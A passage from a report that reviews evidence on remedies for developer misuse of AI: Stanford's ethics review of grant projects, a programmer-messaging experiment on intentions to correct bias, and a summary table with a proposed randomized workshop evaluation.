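Stanford University has tried a more forceful remedy, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The university releases the money only after the researchers complete the review.

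Researchers write conference ethics statements when the work is finished and they want to publish, whereas Stanford's review happens early enough that changing the plan may only require rewriting a page. The review also makes researchers think about misuse if they haven't already, and those who say that someone else would do the work anyway have to persuade a panel that has no stake in the project.

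The review worked with a large AI grant programme in its first year. All the researchers who answered the evaluation said they would submit future projects to the review, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Because the group was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often.

A reported change in design is better evidence than a longer ethics statement. But the researchers were judging their own projects, and some may have been polite about the process because their funding depended on it. The evaluation did not check whether the projects went on to cause less harm, or even whether all the researchers kept their promises. The review also does not apply to companies, hobbyists or professors with other funding. Funders could extend its reach, and Hanke and colleagues report that several funders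 of biological research have agreed to review safety and security before they award money. However, the guidance for those reviews did not yet cover purely computational work.

### Why intentions are weak evidence

Employers might also try to change how programmers see their own role. In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons (2024) recruited 263 programmers in the United States online and randomly assigned them to one of two messages. One presented technology as something that people steer, which gives programmers a great deal of responsibility. The other presented technology as developing independently of what people do. The researchers then measured how strongly the programmers intended to correct bias in AI systems.

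Programmers who got the message about responsibility expressed stronger intentions than those who got the message about inevitability. The difference came mainly from programmers who were comfortable with inequality between social groups. Those who preferred equality had strong intentions whichever message they got. Because the experiment compared the two messages only with each other, it can't show whether the responsibility message raised intentions or the inevitability message lowered them. If the inevitability message lowered them, the claim may do some harm just by circulating among programmers.

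The message about responsibility is based on the idea that technology is a tool under human control. The face-swapping developers defended themselves with a similar idea, but they were thinking of the people who use the tool, while the experiment reminded programmers of their own role in making it.

The experiment is decent evidence that a message can change what programmers say they want to do, but learning what they then do would require observing them at work. Stating an intention in an online study was easy because the programmers had no deadline to miss, no manager to disappoint and no feature to give up. Most people can also guess which answer about bias sounds better. Even programmers who mean what they say may lack the power to act on it, as happened to the engineers whose employers overruled them.

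### What the researchers measured

| Remedy | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Decisions in invented scenarios | No observable effect |
| Card game | Discussion and later interviews | Broader discussion, but little prospect of changing products |
| Google's workshops | No comparison with other teams | Effect unknown |
| Sticky stories | Awareness of harms; changes reported by nine people | More kinds of harm listed; too few replies to judge conduct |
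| Stanford's review | Researchers' own reports of design changes | 58% said it had influenced their design |
| Message about responsibility | Intention to correct bias | Stronger, mainly among people comfortable with inequality |

None of these studies measured whether misuse fell. That would be difficult for software that anyone can download, but much easier for hosted products. A company with 40 product teams could give a workshop to 20 of them, chosen at random, and six months later send every product the same hundred abusive requests. If the products of the teams that took the workshop complied less often than the others, and still answered ordinary requests as well as before, the workshop would have helped.
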